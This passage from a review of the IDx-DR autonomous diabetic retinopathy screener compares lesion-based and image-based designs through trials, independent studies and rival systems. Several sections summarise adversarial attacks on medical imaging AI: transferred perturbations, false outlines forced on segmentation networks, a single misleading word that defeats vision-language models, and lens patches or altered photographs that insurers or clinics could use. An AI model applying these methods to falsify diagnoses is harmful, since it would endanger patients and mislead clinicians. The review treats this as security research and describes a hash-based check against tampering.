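| Different architecture, different photographs | 0.66 |
| Different architecture, half as many photographs, all different | 0.80 |

Pre-training on everyday photographs had an even larger effect. When the target and the substitute shared an architecture and were both pre-trained, the attack reduced the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. When the substitute had a different architecture and no pre-training, the target's AUC was still 0.86.

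An image-based network can therefore appear very vulnerable or fairly robust, depending on which substitute the attacker uses. This weakens the inference from the 2018 comparison, because the hybrid differed from CNN-0 in more ways than these networks differed from each other. A better comparison would include adversarial images made on a second lesion-based system.

Differences between networks do not reliably protect them, though. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports an attack on large general-purpose networks for analysing tissue slides. The researchers computed a single pattern of changes on one network, and the same pattern also reduced the accuracy of six others whose parameters they had not used.

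Even so, IDx-DR's unusual structure and private code probably make a transferred attack harder. Google's 2016 network used a pre-trained Inception-v3, so an attacker could more easily build a similar network, though without Google's training photographs. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers avoid standard components where they can and limit what they publish about a system's design. Developers of image-based systems could follow the same advice. The advice conflicts somewhat with Abràmoff's case for designs that outsiders can inspect, although Bortsova and colleagues would still have developers publish how they evaluated the system.

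Changing the type of network may also help. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* compared CNNs with vision transformers on tissue slides. The two were equally accurate on unaltered images, but the transformers were "orders of magnitude more robust" to both direct and transferred attacks. But Zbrzezny and Grzybowski cite a study of non-medical images that found transformers as vulnerable as CNNs to direct attacks.

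### Attacks on networks that locate structures

A lesion-based system is only as robust as its detectors, and researchers have fooled networks that do similar work. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe a 2019 attack by Ozbulak and colleagues on a U-Net, a type of network that outlines structures in an image, in this case the optic disc in retinal images used to assess glaucoma. The attackers made the network draw a false outline of their choice by changing the images in ways that were largely invisible to people. In 2021 Shao and colleagues reported a more effective version of the attack.

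More recent work on CT scans supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested a network that detects and locates a target in a scan. The researchers attacked each function with a gradient method. Attacks on detection succeeded up to about 75% of the time while the changes remained imperceptible.

Neither network was a retinal lesion detector. But most of IDx-DR's detectors are CNNs too, so an attacker with access to their parameters could probably fool them one at a time. It is less clear whether one set of invisible changes to an image could fool enough of them to reverse the diagnosis.

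IDx-DR's lesion-based design restricts how an attack can work. An altered photograph can change the diagnosis only by changing the detectors' outputs, and an engineer who checked those might notice that a detector had missed an obvious hemorrhage. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on 52 skin lesions and found that they could describe a lesion properly and still give the wrong diagnosis. Adding one misleading word to the image or its file data reduced their accuracy from about 60% to almost zero but left their descriptions largely intact.

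Lesion detectors offer no such protection if the attacker alters the lesions. If someone convincingly erased the hemorrhages from a retinal photograph, even a perfect hemorrhage detector would find none. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, researchers used a generative network to change the parts of mammograms that mattered for the diagnosis. The altered images fooled a diagnostic AI in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five radiologists each identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

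### Deliberate attacks and accidental errors

Abràmoff and his co-authors have cited his group's work on adversarial images as evidence that black boxes risk catastrophic failure in general. Adversarial images do show that a network's diagnosis can change when the visible lesions have not. But they provide little evidence of how often this happens by accident. Adversarial changes are calculated from a gradient, unlike the effects of a dusty lens or a noisy sensor, and Bortsova and colleagues found that randomly shuffled changes of the same size had almost no effect.

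A system could also resist attacks but fail on blurred photographs, or the reverse. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* therefore separates "adversarial robustness" from "natural robustness", the ability to cope with ordinary corruption and differences in equipment. The two may be related. In *AdvBlur*, Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) added adversarially blurred photographs to the training data of a DR classifier to help it cope with different cameras, populations and imaging conditions. On outside datasets, the classifier performed about as well as the best existing methods for that problem.

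Finlayson and colleagues suggest two motives for deliberate attacks in ophthalmology. If an insurer had to pay for surgery whenever an AI confirmed DR, it could alter photographs of mild cases so that the AI missed them. An ophthalmologist who wanted more patients to treat could fix an adversarial patch to the camera lens so that the AI read every photograph as positive. With IDx-DR, the insurer's attack would be the more dangerous of the two, because no specialist would see the patients whose disease the system missed.

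A dishonest clinic could also just submit another patient's photograph. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinal images are almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect the swap by comparing the photograph with earlier ones. An adversarial image would pass that check because it still shows the right patient's retina.

Invisible changes are most useful to an attacker when a person will look at the photograph. With an autonomous system, nobody normally does, so a cruder alteration might work if it passed the image-quality check. The Iowa experiments did not test cruder alterations.

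Zbrzezny and Grzybowski found no reports of real adversarial attacks in medicine. They also asked the owners of several commercial models to take part in joint tests, but none agreed. To prevent tampering, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the camera could store a hash, a short code calculated from the image file, as soon as it takes a photograph. The server could then recalculate the code and reject any file that had changed. This would protect image-based and lesion-based systems equally, but it would not detect a patch on the lens.

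## Evidence from patients, new cameras and rival systems

Clinicians are much more likely to encounter cataracts, unfamiliar cameras and other eye diseases than adversarial images. Several studies show how IDx-DR performs in these situations, but few compare its design with another.

### The 2018 trial

In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial that led to the FDA authorisation. At 10 US primary care sites, they enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of DR. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside firm held the software so that IDx could not change it during the trial.

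The Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for clinical trials of DR, supplied the reference diagnoses. Its certified photographers took stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice the area that IDx-DR analyses, as well as optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. Three expert readers then graded the photographs without seeing IDx-DR's results.

Of the 819 people with both a reference diagnosis and an IDx-DR result, 198 had mtmDR. IDx-DR flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the 621 people without mtmDR. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, but its confidence interval extends below 85%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of the people whom the reading centre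 could grade, and flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of DR.

Sensitivity was lower than the 97% that the almost identical 2016 hybrid system had reached on Messidor-2. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the stereoscopic reference photographs, which can reveal macular edema without exudates. Any system working from flat photographs would face the same limit.

The trial is good evidence that IDx-DR works in primary care, but only weak evidence that lesion detectors are better than image-based systems, because no image-based system analysed the same photographs.

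### Other eye diseases

Out-of-distribution inputs are images unlike those a system was trained on, such as photographs of another disease. The trial provides little evidence about how IDx-DR handles them. It excluded people with a known retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein that can cause many hemorrhages. A hemorrhage detector would probably respond to these, so the patient might get a useful referral even though the system had mistaken the occlusion for diabetic retinopathy.

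Some participants did have signs of other conditions. IDx-DR returned "mtmDR detected" for 13 of 26 people with drusen (yellowish deposits under the retina) or wasting of the retina's pigment layer, and for 5 of 11 people with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma. It returned the same result for 29% of all 819 people.

These results may not have been errors. None of the 37 findings came with retinal thickening on OCT, but the paper does not report how many of these people also had mtmDR. If few did, the exudate detector may have mistaken drusen for exudates. With numbers this small, 5 out of 11 could easily be due to chance.

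The rest would not have been referred. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had some form of glaucoma and that some others had macular degeneration that called for preventive supplements. An image-based network trained only on DR grades could miss these diseases too.

Specificity was lower in younger people. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the exudate detector flagged reflective membranes as exudates. If so, an error by one detector was enough to cause unnecessary referrals, despite the redundancy. The detector's outputs for the misclassified patients could have tested this explanation, but the paper reports no such check.

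### Race and missing results

The trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but it could have missed a moderate difference. If Black participants made up the same share of the people with mtmDR as of the whole group, only about 56 Black participants had mtmDR. With so few, the trial could easily have failed to detect a gap in sensitivity of less than about 10 percentage points.

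The accuracy figures also leave out 73 people who completed the procedures but had no usable result. Black participants made up 28.2% of the accuracy analysis (231 of 819) and 46.6% of those left out (34 of 73). Overall, 12.8% of Black participants had no usable result, compared with 6.2% of everyone else.

The paper states that race did not differ significantly between the two groups, but a chi-squared test of Black participants against all others gives p ≈ 0.001. The reported test may have compared all the racial categories together.

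Of the 73 people left out, 40 lacked a complete grading from the reading centre, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of the other 33. The paper does not break down these two groups by race, so the gap does not show that IDx-DR's image-quality check was biased. Cataracts may also explain some of the gap, since lens problems were much more common among the people left out. Still, even if IDx-DR is equally accurate across groups, some groups may be less likely to get a result.

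### A handheld camera

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a version of the system for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, with lower contrast and a smaller field of view. Digital Diagnostics, which funded the trial, first modified the image-quality check and the diagnostic algorithm to compensate. The trial enrolled 626 people at eight US primary care sites and again used the Wisconsin reading centre.

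| Result per patient | 2018 trial, tabletop camera | 2024 trial, handheld camera |
|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy analysis | 819 | 567 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 82.2% |
| Received a diagnosis | 96.1% | 95.8% |

The handheld version missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, including 12 with macular edema. The reading centre's experts missed the same 14 eyes and nine more when they had only the handheld photographs, so the camera probably caused most of these misses by leaving lesions out of the frame or failing to show the swelling.

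Abràmoff and colleagues conclude that the system outperformed the experts on the same photographs. Its sensitivity per eye was 79.6%, against 67.2% for the experts. But its specificity was lower, at 88.4% against 99.8%, so the experts may simply have required stronger evidence before calling an eye diseased.

The choice of reference standard also had a large effect. The system's sensitivity per eye rose from 79.6% to 97.3% when the team scored the same outputs against the experts' grades of the handheld photographs. A system can therefore look much more sensitive in a study that uses ordinary photographs as its reference than in one that uses the Wisconsin standard.

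The trial shows that the company could adapt the system to a new camera and keep its accuracy above the required minimum. It does not show that lesion detectors can work with a new camera without being adapted, because the paper gives no results for the original version on the handheld photographs. Developers of an image-based system could also retrain it for a new camera. Separate detectors might make the job easier, but the paper does not report how much work or new data the adaptation took.

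Abràmoff and colleagues accept the lower sensitivity because more clinics could afford the camera. They calculate that the handheld version would find more cases overall if it reached at least 1.07 times as many patients. They also list lower computing needs, below 10²⁶ operations, as an advantage over "straight shot" image-based CNNs. But networks like Google's 2016 system also need far less computing than that, so this limit doesn't distinguish the two designs.

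*From validation to public health impact*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies of various systems. Overall sensitivity was 94% and specificity 89% on gradable photographs, and the type of camera explained part of the variation between studies.

### Independent studies of IDx-DR

Several European groups outside the company have tested IDx-DR. In the Netherlands, van der Heijden and colleagues used it to screen 1,410 people with type 2 diabetes. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* reports a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients* (2022), by Sedova, Hajdu and colleagues in Vienna, compared IDx-DR with human grading of ultra-widefield photographs. Schmidt-Erfurth, who favours letting networks find their own biomarkers, was a co-author.

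Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024) conducted the larger study, *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, at an eye hospital in Lausanne. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024) tested IDx-DR alongside a rival system in Poland for *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*.

| Place | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
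|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, EURODIAB criteria | 1,410 | 91% | 84% |
| Netherlands, international criteria | 1,410 | 68% | 86% |
| Vienna | 54 | 100% | 47% |
| Lausanne | 1,141 | 100% | 91% |
| Poland | 758 | 99.3% | 69.0% |

The Lausanne figures in the table come from the paper's patient counts, with moderate or severe DR treated as grounds for referral. IDx-DR put 102 people in those categories, and specialists agreed that only four of them needed referral. This looks worse than it is, because the programme screened low-risk patients whose earlier examinations had found no DR. When disease is that rare, even a fairly specific test produces mostly false alarms. The perfect sensitivity is based on only those four people.

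Image quality may have been the largest problem in Lausanne. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 209 of the 1,350 people screened, and Riotto and colleagues left those 209 people out of the analysis.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) found a higher failure rate among 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not get a full set of photographs for 10.5% of them, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. The task was harder than in normal use because staff did not widen patients' pupils and could not retake photographs that IDx-DR had rejected.

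Failures were more common in some groups. Staff could not get a full set of photographs for 40% of the 47 patients photographed with a Zeiss camera. IDx-DR could diagnose only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 mm. A medical student's rate of unusable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth. Hunfeld and colleagues examined each factor separately, so some of these effects may overlap.

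Rejecting a photograph is safer than making a wrong diagnosis from it if the patient then sees a specialist. But this protection comes from the image-quality check, which runs before the lesion detectors, and an image-based system could use a similar check.

Among the German patients who got a result, IDx-DR gave a more severe grade than the ophthalmologist's examination in 41.0% and a milder one in 4.8%. Some of the apparent overestimates may have reflected real disease, since ophthalmologists can miss lesions when they look through a lens. But IDx-DR differed similarly from ophthalmologists' grades of the same photographs, with 43.6% overestimated and 0.9% underestimated.

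Most of these studies found few missed cases but many false alarms. Redundant detectors that raised an alarm too easily would produce this pattern, but so would a cautious threshold in an image-based system. The European versions also report several levels of severity, so their thresholds may differ from the one in the US trial.

### Rival systems

The Polish study compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, made by the Dutch company Thirona, on the same 758 patients. IDx-DR missed one of the 142 people with referable disease and raised 191 false alarms. RetCAD missed 15 and raised 32 false alarms, giving it a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 94.8%.

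Neither system was better on both measures, and a different threshold could have changed the balance between them. Grzybowski and colleagues could not compare the systems across all thresholds because IDx-DR gave only categories. The study also included only patients whose photographs passed IDx-DR's quality check. The paper describes both systems as based on CNNs, but this does not establish whether RetCAD has separate lesion detectors.

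Two other comparisons also do not settle the choice between lesions and whole images. Grzybowski and colleagues report that Medios AI had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% on 807 Polish patients, compared with 99% and 68% for IDx-DR. *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, an earlier pilot with 170 patients, reports that IDx-DR agreed with a human grader on 93.3% of positive cases and 95.5% of negative ones, while RetinaLyze agreed on at most 89.7% and 93.6%. RetinaLyze began as a lesion-detection system itself, so the result is weak evidence for either approach.

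*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) was a much larger test, with 311,604 photographs from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The researchers invited 23 companies, including IDx, which did not take part. Only five companies did, submitting seven algorithms. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the veterans' hospitals' original grades for any DR, including mild disease.

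One algorithm missed about a quarter of the cases of proliferative DR, the most advanced form, in a set that experts had regraded. Readers cannot link this failure to a design, because Lee and colleagues had agreed to identify the algorithms only by letter. The results show that neither regulatory approval nor clinical use guarantees good performance on new patients.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) does name the systems tested. Eight of the 25 invited manufacturers took part, and Digital Diagnostics again did not. The test covered about 200,000 screening visits in North East London, where many patients are Black or South Asian. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for referable disease and was at least 95.8% in every system for proliferative DR.

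This study is also a better test of racial bias than the IDx-DR trials, because it was designed to measure accuracy precisely in each of the three main ethnic groups. Sensitivity for the more severe stages was largely consistent across ethnic groups in all eight systems. False alarm rates were less even, differing within a single system by 0.5 to 44 percentage points across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation. The paper does not group the systems by type of design, so it cannot show whether lesion detectors would reduce these differences.

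Both large tests included EyeArt, made by the US company Eyenuk. It is one of two systems besides IDx-DR that the FDA has cleared for DR. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives its sensitivity in the trial behind its 2020 clearance as 95.5%, higher than IDx-DR's 87.2%. The two trials had different patients, so this does not show that EyeArt is more sensitive. In a later study of 30,000 UK patients, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 54% for referable disease or ungradable photographs. The other cleared system is AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health. The review does not give its accuracy or describe the internal design of either system, so their clearance does not support either side of Abràmoff's argument.

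An older Scottish system shows a possible drawback of building in human knowledge. Its programmers wrote the grading rules by hand, and Scotland has used it since 2012. *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* reports that it has a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 67.4%. But the system cannot process photographs centred on the optic disc, which other UK programmes use. IDx-DR's learned detectors do not have this limit.

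### General-purpose and foundation models

In *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (2025), Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff used the Messidor-2 photographs to test four commercial models that accept both text and images. None had received special training for the task. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 63%. xAI's Grok 2 had an AUC of at most 0.66, and the team could not calculate one for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

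The scores come from 2024 models that their makers have since replaced, so they are not a guide to current models. Even the 0.83 may be too high, because Messidor-2 is public and the models may have seen it during training. A poor score from a general-purpose model not trained for the task also doesn't show that a purpose-built image-based network would fail. Hunt and colleagues suggest that state medical boards could one day license general-purpose models to assist doctors, if the models passed strict tests for each task. Abràmoff is therefore open to a role for models without lesion detectors, at least when a doctor stays involved.

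Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, test performance on unfamiliar photographs more directly. They took three networks that others had trained on large image collections and left their parameters unchanged. They trained a small classifier on each network's output, using 3,662 photographs from India, then tested the classifiers on 1,744 of the French photographs in Messidor-2.

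| Network | Original training | AUC, Indian photographs | AUC, Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical images with text | 0.985 | 0.915 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Everyday photographs | 0.981 | 0.745 |
| RETFound | About 1.6 million retinal images | 0.983 | 0.697 |

All three did almost equally well on the Indian photographs, so those results did not indicate how much worse two of them would do on the French ones. RETFound, though trained on retinal images, did worse than a network trained on everyday photographs. MedSigLIP's advantage may be partly due to its input images, which have four times as many pixels.

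The drops support Abràmoff's concern that a network without lesion detectors can learn features that do not carry over to new cameras and populations. But Poyrazer and colleagues deliberately kept the main networks fixed, and full training on retinal grades might have made them more robust. Google's 2016 network was trained that way and was about as accurate on Messidor-2 as on photographs from US screening sites.
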